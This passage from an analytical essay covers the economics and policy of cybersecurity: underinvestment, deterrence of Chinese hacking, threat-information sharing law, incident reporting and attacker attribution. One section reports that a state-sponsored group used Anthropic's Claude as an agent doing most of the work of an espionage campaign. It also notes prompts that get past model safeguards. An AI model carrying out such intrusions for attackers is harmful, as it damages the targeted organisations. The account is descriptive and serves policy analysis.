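The example considers one company in isolation, but attacks often arrive through a supplier or business partner, as NotPetya did. This exposure weakens a company's incentive to spend on its own security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) shows that identical firms in this position may end up either all investing in security or all neglecting it.

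They begin with two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. A bomb would cost an airline 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb in luggage it checks in itself. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance of receiving a bomb in a transferred bag. Screening costs 185 and doesn't cover transferred bags. If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile because 185 is less than the expected loss of 200. If the other doesn't, the airline expects to lose 285 with screening and 280 without, so it doesn't screen. Both would be better off if both screened, but neither gains by screening alone.

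The problem is worse in computer networks, because a virus that enters through one unprotected machine can infect all the rest, whereas a bomb explodes on only one aircraft. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks, with the same numbers and nine of ten firms unprotected, protection is worth buying for the tenth only if it costs less than about 77. With fifty firms the limit is close to 1, and the incentive to buy protection approaches zero as the network grows.

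That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that a firm's own defences do nothing against infections from inside the network. Real companies can limit what a supplier's software can reach, or change supplier. But the model does explain why a government may need to get only some of the firms to invest. Once enough of them do, the rest have a reason to follow.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard means taking less care because somebody else carries part of the risk. Insurance is the usual example. Kunreuther and Heal warn that it can discourage investment in security if the insurer cannot tell which customers are careless. They also cite work by Peter Orszag and Joseph Stiglitz on fire protection, in which more government spending on security tends to reduce what individuals spend.

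State threats against hackers could have the same effect. In the worked example, suppose fear of punishment reduces the chance of an attempt from certainty to one in four. The company now expects a quarter of its former losses and cuts its budget from $10 million to $2.5 million. An attempt would then succeed one time in three, and the penalty needed to deter it would rise from $147 million to $313 million. If the chance of an attempt fell below one in nine, the company would spend nothing extra.

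The company is still safer than before, since its overall risk of a breach falls from 16.7% to 8.3%, but the risk would have fallen to 4.2% if the company had not cut its budget. The greater danger comes from attackers whom threats of punishment do not deter. The threat of sanctions may restrain a government that trades with the United States but have no effect on a criminal whom Russia declines to extradite, and that criminal then faces weaker defences.

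How strongly companies behave this way is uncertain. They seldom publish detailed security budgets, and few have seen state threats work clearly enough to rely on them. Rescue money is probably a more immediate temptation, because a company can count on a loan guarantee more easily than on the threat of indictment to deter foreign hackers.

### Regulation, liability and subsidy

A government can require spending that companies would not choose. In the example, raising spending from $10 million to $45 million leaves the company $24.5 million worse off, so a fine would have to exceed that amount to make compliance worthwhile, even if every violation were punished. The European Union's NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for essential services, allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Only the turnover-based fine is large enough to change a large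 company's choice.

*The Role of the State in the Private-Sector Cybersecurity Challenge*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, says that regulators avoid detailed commands partly because security is hard to measure. An inspector can confirm that a company has a firewall and a written policy, but cannot determine how likely it is to be breached. American rules also differ from sector to sector, and CSIS calls them fragmented and slow to keep up with the technology. It wants Congress to require, or at least strongly encourage, a comprehensive check of government and civilian networks.

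Some economists doubt that the problem is large enough to need this. The Mercatus Center's *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure* argues that an externality does not prove that a market has failed, that the alleged failures are much smaller than they look, and that naive regulation could do more harm than good. The argument holds where a company buys an all-or-nothing fix to protect itself, because the fix also protects its customers and no rule is necessary. It is weaker where risk falls gradually with spending, as in the example, because the company stops too early, and where customers can't judge what they are buying. Lawfare compares security to the used-car market, where the seller knows the car's condition and the buyer does not, and finds that investors and regulators lack information too.

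Liability would make companies count other people's losses without officials having to specify the defences. In the airline example, an airline liable for bombs it passes on would pay up to 300 for screening, instead of at most 200. But the source of a loss can be hard to prove. Kunreuther and Heal recall that investigators needed many months to establish which bag held the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 and where the bag came from. Tracing a stolen password through several suppliers can be just as hard.

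Europe has gone further than the United States in making software makers liable for defects. American software makers usually disclaim liability in their licences. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed legislation to change that, but none passed while it was in office. A European directive treats software as a product, and makers of defective software sold from 9 December 2026 can be liable for the damage. The directive covers harm to individuals but not to businesses, so it would exclude most of the losses in an attack like NotPetya.

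The breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, shows that a company's liability can leave out important harms from an attack. In 2017 intruders took the records of about 147 million people after the company had failed to install a published software fix. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities, and seven months later prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers with the theft. But the settlement did not cover whatever value the records have to Chinese intelligence, which any court would have struggled to estimate.

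Subsidies suit owners who cannot afford to comply. In the example, paying the company $24.5 million would leave it no worse off and save society about $82 million in expected costs. But the government has to pay, and some of the money will go to companies that would have paid for the defences anyway, whereas no one pays a fine if companies comply. CSIS recommends federal funds for small businesses, local utilities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. That seems right, since a fine on a town waterworks only takes money from the people it serves. Regulation fits large companies better because they can pay for their own defences.

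### What a government gains by showing its strength

Governments also have to decide how much to spend on appearing formidable. The political scientist Nadiya Kostyuk, who has studied this choice, uses "public" cyber capacity to mean institutions and efforts that outsiders can observe, not capacity owned by the state. At Harvard's Belfer Center, she argued that simply establishing a cyber unit and disclosing its estimated budget and staff may make a country's threats more credible.

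Kostyuk (2021), in *Deterrence in the Cyber Realm*, finds that middle powers with few cyber weapons can use visible institutions to deter attacks that would seriously damage their economies, but only against adversaries susceptible to the costs those institutions create. States tend to overspend on these institutions, though, which leaves them with less real capacity than they could have had. Weak states overspend to look strong, and strong states do it to avoid being mistaken for weak states pretending to be strong.

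Kostyuk did not set out to compare governments with companies, and her evidence from election interference shows only that the results are plausible. Still, the finding is relevant to how a government divides its budget. Foreign governments can see the signal sent by a new command with a published headcount, but not a quiet programme to replace exposed controllers in water plants. A government that cares too much about the signal will neglect the defences that would reduce the penalty it has to threaten.

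### Five Chinese officers and a promise

A state can punish a cyberattack without launching one in return. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* compares much of cyber deterrence to deterring crime, which governments do imperfectly and with ordinary legal tools. The United States has relied heavily on indictments and sanctions, and its dealings with China between 2014 and 2016 are the best available test of these measures.

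In May 2014 the United States indicted five officers of Unit 61398, a Chinese military unit that the security company Mandiant had publicly accused of hacking the year before. Prosecutors alleged that the officers had hacked Westinghouse, US Steel, Alcoa and other American organisations, as far back as 2006. According to the indictment, Westinghouse lost technical designs for nuclear plant components while negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.

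None of the five has stood trial. An indictment does little to punish a serving officer directly, beyond preventing him from travelling safely to countries that might hand him over. It was probably most useful as evidence about q, because it showed that the United States could identify individuals and was prepared to say so despite some damage to diplomatic relations.

The United States next threatened sanctions against people with more to lose. An executive order of April 2015 allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of those responsible for serious cyberattacks and of companies that knowingly profited from stolen trade secrets. At the end of August, a few weeks before President Xi's state visit, *The Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for urgent talks. The two presidents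 announced their agreement on 25 September, and the United States did not impose the sanctions.

The agreement covered only theft for commercial advantage, not ordinary espionage. It would not have barred China's suspected theft, made public that summer, of some 22 million people's records from the American government's personnel office.

### What FireEye's figures show

In June 2016 the security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, which followed 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. The report counted 262 intrusions into organisations' networks between early 2013 and early 2016, 182 of them in the United States. Intrusions had fallen by about 90% in two years.

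The decline looks like a striking success for punishment, and the timing partly supports that reading. FireEye dated the decline from around the middle of 2014, shortly after the indictment, and saw the sharpest fall in the months before the agreement, when sanctions were under discussion. Since most of the fall came before the agreement, the timing doesn't support the popular view that the agreement caused it.

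In those two years, Xi was also running an anti-corruption campaign and reorganising the military, which probably curbed officers who hacked companies for private profit and brought the rest under closer control. Some of the work appears to have moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were generally more careful, so their intrusions were harder to count. Chinese groups may also have turned to other countries. The Russian company Kaspersky reported a sharp rise in Chinese attacks on Russian industry in 2016. FireEye itself treated the agreement as one influence among many.

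FireEye's count included only intrusions that it or its partners detected, mostly in the networks of paying customers. Those customers were also improving their defences, which may account for some of the change. The count also doesn't show what the thieves took, and one stolen engine design could be worth more to a Chinese manufacturer than everything taken in fifty careless break-ins.

Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility*, argues that the United States still needs better measures of whether deterrence works. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China covered only commercial theft, so a decisive test of deterrence would have had to separate that from ordinary espionage. If fear of sanctions had changed Chinese policy, theft for companies should have fallen while spying on governments continued. The reorganisation of China's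 military would more likely have disrupted both. FireEye's headline total of intrusions doesn't separate the two, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Threats seem to have contributed to a real but temporary reduction. Complaints resumed as relations worsened. In November 2018, during the trade war, Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that China was no longer keeping the agreement. The next month, prosecutors charged two men linked to the Ministry of State Security with a hacking campaign against companies that manage other companies' computer systems. If China had kept its promise out of fear of sanctions, it would have had much less reason to do so once the United States was imposing tariffs anyway, because it had less favourable treatment left to lose.

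### Why the 2015 result has been hard to repeat

The United States has since used the same tools against Russia, Iran and North Korea without getting a comparable promise. In December 2016 it sanctioned two Russian intelligence services for interfering in that year's presidential election, and in 2018 it indicted 12 Russian military intelligence officers, but Russian operations continued. In 2015 China had a state visit to protect and companies that wanted access to American markets, whereas the United States had less to take away from governments already under heavy sanctions.

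Indictments occasionally lead to prison. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who helped military hackers steal designs for American aircraft, was living in Canada when police arrested him in 2014, and he was later sentenced to nearly four years. Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer, was arrested after travelling to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years. Both cases depended on the suspect leaving China, so they are a warning mainly to people who need to travel abroad.

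Delay also weakens punishment. The 2014 indictment described conduct up to eight years old, and the United States brought charges over the Iranian attacks on banks almost three years after they ended. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defence institute RUSI, urges governments to "break inertia" and respond faster, including by economic and diplomatic means. Prosecutors, however, need time to gather evidence they can show in court. Sanctions require less proof, so governments can impose them sooner but can also more easily get them wrong.

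A state can impose a much larger penalty by punishing the company that benefits from a theft instead of the hacker. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department cut off the Chinese chip maker Fujian Jinhua from American equipment, and days later prosecutors accused it of receiving secrets stolen from Micron. The alleged thieves were employees who had changed jobs, but the restriction would work the same way after a hack. Jinhua's plans for mass production collapsed within months, but in 2024 an American judge acquitted the company, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case.

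## How companies and governments share threat information and work together

A government that wants to punish an attacker needs evidence, and companies hold much of it. Companies can also block attacks with less work if they warn one another, because attackers reuse the same servers, malware and methods on many victims. The first victim may spend weeks working out what happened, and if it then tells other companies what to look for, they can stop the same attack in minutes. But the first victim pays for the investigation and takes the risk of disclosing what it found, while most of the benefit goes to others. It therefore has a reason to share too little, much as it does to spend too little on security.

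### How a warning travels

Suppose a regional power company finds an unfamiliar program on a control-centre server, and the program contacts the same foreign internet address every night. The address is a threat indicator, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) as a technical sign that an attack is coming, under way or already over. Another company that received the warning could search its own records for the address.

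Before a company can warn others about an attack, its analysts have to recognise it, and a small utility may employ nobody who reads the logs. Lawyers then worry that customers will sue, that a regulator will open an inquiry, or that the records contain personal data the company has no right to share. Managers may not want competitors and investors to learn that intruders got in. Any of these concerns can delay a warning for weeks, and by then the attacker may have stopped using the internet address in the warning.

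If the company decides to share, it can tell its industry's sharing centre or report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA estimates that its online form takes 30 minutes, including time to gather the information. Since November 2026 the form has used the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques. One foreign address means little alone, but CISA can connect reports from different victims and warn other likely targets. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) explains that consistent terms make this easier.

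Government secrecy can stop the warning here. If American spies already know the address from watching the group behind it, officials can't confirm the company's suspicion without risking their source. According to Biesecker, a 2010 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that companies generally met the government's expectations of cooperation, but agencies did not consistently meet the companies' expectations, partly because of restrictions on what the agencies could share. Only 27% of the private-sector respondents in GAO's survey said they were getting timely and usable warnings to a great or moderate extent.

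CISA may finally send the address to thousands of other defenders, whose software can block it automatically. By then it may be nearly useless, because attackers change addresses easily, and one they rented from a cloud company may belong to an innocent customer a week later. An analyst who receives a long list of addresses with no explanation also can't tell which ones matter.

A prompt and useful warning doesn't help if nobody acts on it. On 25 November 2023, the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers took control of equipment at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA published a warning three days later, and by 1 December American and Israeli agencies had jointly advised utilities to change default passwords and take controllers off the open internet. The July 2026 hackers still exploited both weaknesses.

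### The 2015 Act and its lapses

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce the legal risk of sharing threat information. It authorises companies to monitor their own networks for security purposes and to share threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government. It protects them from lawsuits and antitrust liability for doing so, and exempts what they share from disclosure under freedom of information laws. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), companies also keep their trade secret protection and legal privilege. In return, they must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

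These protections are limited. A company that reports to the government generally gets protection from lawsuits only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's channels, so a phone call to an FBI agent may not qualify. The Act also protects the company only from lawsuits over sharing information, not from lawsuits over the breach itself. If the power company had ignored a published software fix, its customers could still sue.

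The Act lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Sharing seems to have continued anyway. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, said he had not seen much change without a long-term extension. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also describes the effect of the first lapse as limited.

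However, the lapses are a poor test of what permanent expiry would do. They were short, and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that Congress made the February renewal retroactive. Companies had good reason to expect Congress to cover the gap retroactively. They also had some reassurance on antitrust even before the Act, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that entered American telephone networks. The FBI praised the companies' cooperation in that case, but they might have cooperated in an intelligence emergency even without the Act.

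In late November 2026, the Act was due to expire on 11 December. The House of Representatives passed a defence bill in July that would extend it to 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations have asked negotiators to keep the provision. But the Senate had not begun to debate its own version of the bill. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, also wants any long renewal to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the defence bill's future uncertain because Democrats are about to take control of both chambers.

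### Sharing centres and joint teams

The sector centres, known as Information Sharing and Analysis Centers or ISACs, are older than the Act. A presidential directive of 1998 encouraged industries to set them up, and banks opened theirs the following year. Members send reports to the centre's staff, who can remove the victim's name before sharing them with other members, including the victim's competitors. This partly solves the problem of commercial secrecy.

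Water utilities' associations launched WaterISAC in 2002. It sends members warnings and analysis and charges them according to their size, but only a few hundred of the roughly 50,000 utilities that supply communities year-round have belonged in recent years. Many town utilities relied instead on a separate centre for state and local governments, which was free until its federal funding ended in September 2025. It now charges a membership fee, which larger utilities can afford more easily than those with the least money and expertise.

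CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 to plan and respond together with other agencies and companies, as well as pass on warnings. The members include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose products run on so many networks that the companies can see an attack spreading. The first major test came that December, when members compared findings about a flaw in Log4j, free software used in thousands of products. The collaborative depends on trust and adequate staffing, and CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

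The National Security Agency (NSA) opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 because classification limits what it can share with companies. The centre's analysts work with companies in an unclassified building outside the agency's secure campus, and turn intelligence into advice that people without security clearances can use. The centre also gives defence contractors free services, including a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites, but a town waterworks would not normally qualify for these.

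### What the inspector general counted

The best figures on sharing come from Automated Indicator Sharing, CISA's system for sending threat indicators from machine to machine. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to CISA's, which sends new indicators to the participant's security equipment. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has audited the system repeatedly and found that it depended on very few contributors.

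Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%, according to an audit reported by The Record. The volume fell largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns. It then recovered from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but the DHS inspector general's office (DHS OIG) found that one private company accounted for most of the increase. That company supplied 89% of the indicators in the system's public collection and 83% in its federal one. At those shares, all other participants together supplied between 1.1 and 1.7 million indicators, compared with about 1 million for the whole system in 2023. The number of users had by then fallen by 65% from its 2020 peak.

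Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. In an earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of what it shared, even as it added participants. Other reviews have been more favourable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that policies under the Act have "positively contributed" to sharing, and Mondaq summarises a joint review in which inspectors general from several departments called sharing adequate but said barriers remained. These findings can all be right, because the automated system is only one channel, and much of the valuable exchange probably takes place in uncounted telephone calls and private chat groups.

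### Mandatory reporting

Congress concluded that voluntary sharing left the government with incomplete information about attacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered organisations to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

These duties are not yet in effect because CISA has not finished the rule they depend on. It published a draft in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still unpublished on 11 November (MeriTalk, 2026) and still under review on 23 November (Bureaucracy Times). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate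 Waits*). The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review (2026).

The draft would cover most companies in the 16 critical sectors that are not small businesses, plus some smaller organisations whose work is especially important. CISA estimated that this would include about 316,000 organisations. Companies object that many of them already report to other agencies, and GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) finds requirements that may duplicate each other in multiple sectors. Under the draft, a report to another agency would be enough if that agency had an agreement to pass the information to CISA.

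Mandatory reports will help officials understand campaigns more than they will help the next victim. Three days is a long time to allow for reporting during an attack, and the water failures in Minnesota in July 2026 all came to light within about that time. The draft also exempts most water systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, so Braham, the town of 1,700 whose pump stopped, would probably not have had to report.

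### What AI developers can see

AI developers can observe some attacks from the attacker's side. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model as an AI agent in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring. Anthropic's staff could see the hackers' instructions to the model, whereas a victim would have seen only the intrusion.

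Any company can use a warning about a malicious address to block it, but a warning about a pattern of suspicious instructions to an AI model is useful mainly to other AI developers, because a group that Anthropic bans can open an account with a competitor the same day. Victims and other defenders need technical indicators they can search for. Anthropic notified the targets it had identified, but some security researchers complained that its public report contained no such indicators.

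Developers share information chiefly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. No inspector general audits the Forum, so outsiders can't tell how much its members exchange. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models' abilities. It also reported that uncertainty about antitrust law limited how much they shared.

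The 2015 Act may not remove that uncertainty, because it doesn't specifically mention AI. A lawyer could argue that a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is a method of defeating a security control, which the Act covers, but the wording is open to dispute. In a report of 20 November 2026, summarised by Bureaucracy Times, GAO said experts saw doubts about liability as a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. The House defence bill would add a definition of AI, which seems sensible whatever happens to the rest of the bill.

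The government has also tried to set up its own ways of sharing information. In January 2025 CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published a guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems, after exercises with AI companies. That July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to pass warnings about AI security to all the critical sectors. A year later the administration launched a different body, which deals with software flaws.

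### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains two voluntary arrangements with AI companies. One is a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The other is a framework for government access to powerful models before release.

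Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This early access is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure. For example, a bank or power company might use the model to find and fix its own weaknesses before hackers could use the model.

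The order also states that nothing in this framework authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. Developers can therefore decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. The government must protect a developer's confidential information and intellectual property, but shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order gives developers no new protection from lawsuits and doesn't require them to report thefts or break-ins. According to Tech Policy Press, the chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee welcomed the order at a hearing that week, saying that the government "cannot be the last to understand what they can do". Because access is voluntary, how soon the government gains that understanding depends partly on the developers.

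The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle, and the White House (2026) said it had already begun to receive flaws and rank them by urgency. It can't order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data. Protection matters because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a foreign spy. The NSA's role may also make companies hesitate to share flaws, since the agency has its own use for unrepaired ones.

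Banks also worry that Gold Eagle might pass their weaknesses to regulators. Project Fortress, the Treasury's existing security programme for banks, promises not to do this, but an expert told American Banker that he had seen no such assurance about Gold Eagle. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises about the clearinghouse were overblown but agreed that it could help organisations decide what to repair first. Even this help may depend on the 2015 Act. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle relies on the Act's protections.

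### A few rivals or thousands of utilities

Water utilities have little commercial reason to keep attacks secret. They serve different towns, so a utility that admits to an intrusion doesn't lose customers to its neighbour. But they lack the staff to detect an attack, describe it and act on warnings from others. There are also so many of them that nobody notices which ones receive information and never contribute any.

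Unlike many infrastructure operators, the leading AI developers have large security teams, and they are few enough that each can see whether the others are sharing information. But they compete for the same customers and investors, and technical details of an attack may reveal how a model or its safeguards work. They also worry more about antitrust, because regulators have greater reason to be suspicious of regular private contact among a few dominant companies.

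Competing firms can still share threat information, as banks do through one of the most established sector centres. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose modelled competing firms and found that sharing alliances bring greater benefits when the firms' products are close substitutes and when the firms are larger. Both conditions fit AI developers, but even if they would gain from sharing, they may still not trust each other enough to do it.

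So AI developers will probably share information more readily than utilities do about outsiders who threaten them all, such as hackers who move from one model to the next, but they are likely to be slower to disclose their own failures. OpenAI, for instance, delayed telling Australia about a breach. An independent investigator could help here. A House bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* would create a board to establish the causes of major cyber and AI incidents. The board's findings could not expose anyone to civil or criminal liability, which should make companies more willing to talk.

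Compulsory reporting has a stronger case than voluntary sharing for failures that a developer would rather hide. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report certain incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The pending federal rule looks more useful because it would probably cover large AI developers as information technology companies, and it would treat a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. But the 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer believes a theft has occurred, so an unnoticed theft will go unreported. The rule also places the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the incident, which makes it poorly suited to cases where the developer's own AI agent is the intruder.

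## When companies name the attacker

Companies that share threat information mostly tell one another how an attack works, but some also tell the public who carried it out. Intelligence agencies used to do most of the attribution, and governments could usually keep an accusation private if they wanted to. Since 2013, security companies have regularly accused foreign governments by name. AI developers have now begun to do the same, using evidence that nobody else has.

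### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators usually need several pieces of evidence to identify an attacker. They begin with traces on the victim's machines, such as malware, login records and the internet addresses that the malware contacted. One address often leads to others, because hackers use the same servers against several victims or register many web domains from one email account. Analysts link intrusions that share tools and servers, so they can follow a group for years before they know who its members are.

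Connecting the group to a government takes other kinds of evidence. A group that steals turbine designs but ignores bank accounts probably works for someone who wants to build turbines. Login times suggest the hackers' time zone and which holidays they observe, and language settings suggest where they grew up. Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages, informers or access to the attacker's network, which companies normally lack.

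Attackers can fake most of this evidence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Investigators also make mistakes without being tricked. In 1998 the US Defense Department blamed Iraq for break-ins to military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Faking every kind of evidence consistently for years is harder, so analysts most trust conclusions that several independent kinds support.

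American intelligence agencies grade their confidence as low, moderate or high. High confidence means they have good information from several sources, not that they are certain. In January 2017, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the election, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. Security companies use the same words but have no common standard for them.

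A government that knows who attacked may still say nothing, because it wants to protect a source, continue negotiations or avoid having to respond. It may also make an accusation without giving evidence. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry claimed to have evidence but did not include it in its post. Outsiders could judge the accusation only by how much they trusted the ministry. A company has less authority than a government, so it usually has to show more of its evidence.

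### The APT1 report

Mandiant, an American company that investigates break-ins for other companies, set the pattern for companies naming attackers. In 2010 it had written that the Chinese government might be authorising a wave of intrusions, but that nobody could determine how far it was involved. Mandiant changed its position on 19 February 2013, when its report *APT1* accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese military of stealing hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organisations since 2006. In the 91 cases where Mandiant could measure how long the hackers stayed in a victim's network, the average was 356 days. They stayed in one network for almost five years.

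The strongest evidence was the hackers' location. They worked through servers they controlled around the world, and over two years Mandiant recorded 1,905 logins to those servers. In 97% of those sessions, the keyboard was set for simplified Chinese. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them in China. When the hackers used one tool to relay their traffic, 613 of the 614 addresses behind it belonged to four networks in Shanghai.

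Mandiant then had to connect a group in Shanghai to one military unit there. Two of the four networks served the Pudong New Area, where Unit 61398 had a 12-storey headquarters with special fibre-optic lines from China Telecom. The unit recruited people trained in computer network operations and required them to know English, and 87% of the victims had their headquarters in English-speaking countries. Mandiant also described three hackers by their online names, including "UglyGorilla", who had asked about China's "cyber troops" on a public forum in 2004.

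This part of the argument was weaker. Millions of people live in Pudong, so the location would have proved little without the match in size, skills and targets. Mandiant acknowledged one other "unlikely possibility", that a secret and well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. The security consultant Jeffrey Carr objected that Mandiant had not seriously tested rival explanations. The best independent support came from the 2014 indictment, which identified one of the unit's officers as UglyGorilla. No court has tested the indictment, but the prosecutors could draw on sources Mandiant did not have.

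China's defence ministry rejected the accusation and pointed out that hackers often hijack other people's internet addresses. The American government had been reluctant to criticise China by name, but it became more direct. Within three weeks President Obama's national security adviser publicly called on Beijing to investigate and stop the theft, and in May the Pentagon's annual report on China attributed some intrusions directly to the Chinese government and military. Mandiant's report was probably one influence among several, since American newspapers had also disclosed break-ins to their own systems by Chinese hackers that winter.

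Exposure disrupted the hackers for a while. They abandoned many of their servers, but by May they were working at 60 to 70% of their earlier level, Mandiant told *The New York Times*. Mandiant had said only that the report might temporarily raise the unit's costs, so this was roughly what it had hoped for.

### What a private accusation gives a government, and what it costs

Companies can publicly name an attacker sooner than governments can. In June 2016 the security company CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence services for breaking into the Democratic National Committee's network. The American government did not formally accuse Russia until October, a month before the election.

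Mandiant based its conclusions entirely on unclassified information and released more than 3,000 technical indicators, so American officials could discuss the unit's activities without revealing what their own spies knew. They could also let the accusation stand without endorsing it, which left them free to decide later whether to respond.

In exchange, the government loses control of when the attacker is named. Mandiant expected the unit to change its methods after reading the report, and admitted this would make the hackers harder to follow. An intelligence agency watching the same servers would have the same problem, and the company might not know the agency was there. Publication can also interfere with an arrest or a summit that officials are preparing.

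Naming the attacker can also put pressure on a government to act. A government that does nothing after a company's accusation may appear to tolerate the attack, even if it privately doubts the evidence. On 26 November 2025, less than two weeks after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign run through Claude, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited Anthropic's report in a letter asking the company to testify.

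Security companies also profit from attention. Mandiant published its report in the week before a large security trade conference, and FireEye bought the company at the end of the year for about $1 billion. Virus Bulletin (2013), a security industry publication, noted the timing but thought the report far too detailed to dismiss as publicity. That seems fair. A commercial motive influences which findings a company publishes, but it doesn't make them false.

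### Which attacks companies leave out

The best study of this selection is Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay's *A tale of two cybers* (2020). They suspected that security companies use public reports to advertise to wealthy customers, and would therefore neglect attacks on civil society (activists, journalists, charities and other groups that can't afford expensive protection). They collected every public report they could find on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018. Of the 700 reports, 629 came from companies and 71 from independent research centres.

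Only 82 of the companies' reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (4%) made it their main subject. Eight tracked attacks with commercial spyware, which private firms sell to governments. Meanwhile, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, detected infrastructure for such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018.

When the companies attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to other governments, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

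These totals don't prove bias, because nobody knows what share of all attacks civil society suffers. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the independent centres also choose their subjects, and one co-author, Ronald Deibert, directs Citizen Lab. Their comparison of reports on a single attacker is more persuasive. Citizen Lab found that 21% of the targets in one Russian campaign belonged to civil society and 24% to government. Yet of 57 company reports on the Russian group thought to be responsible, 15 mentioned civil society and only two gave it priority.

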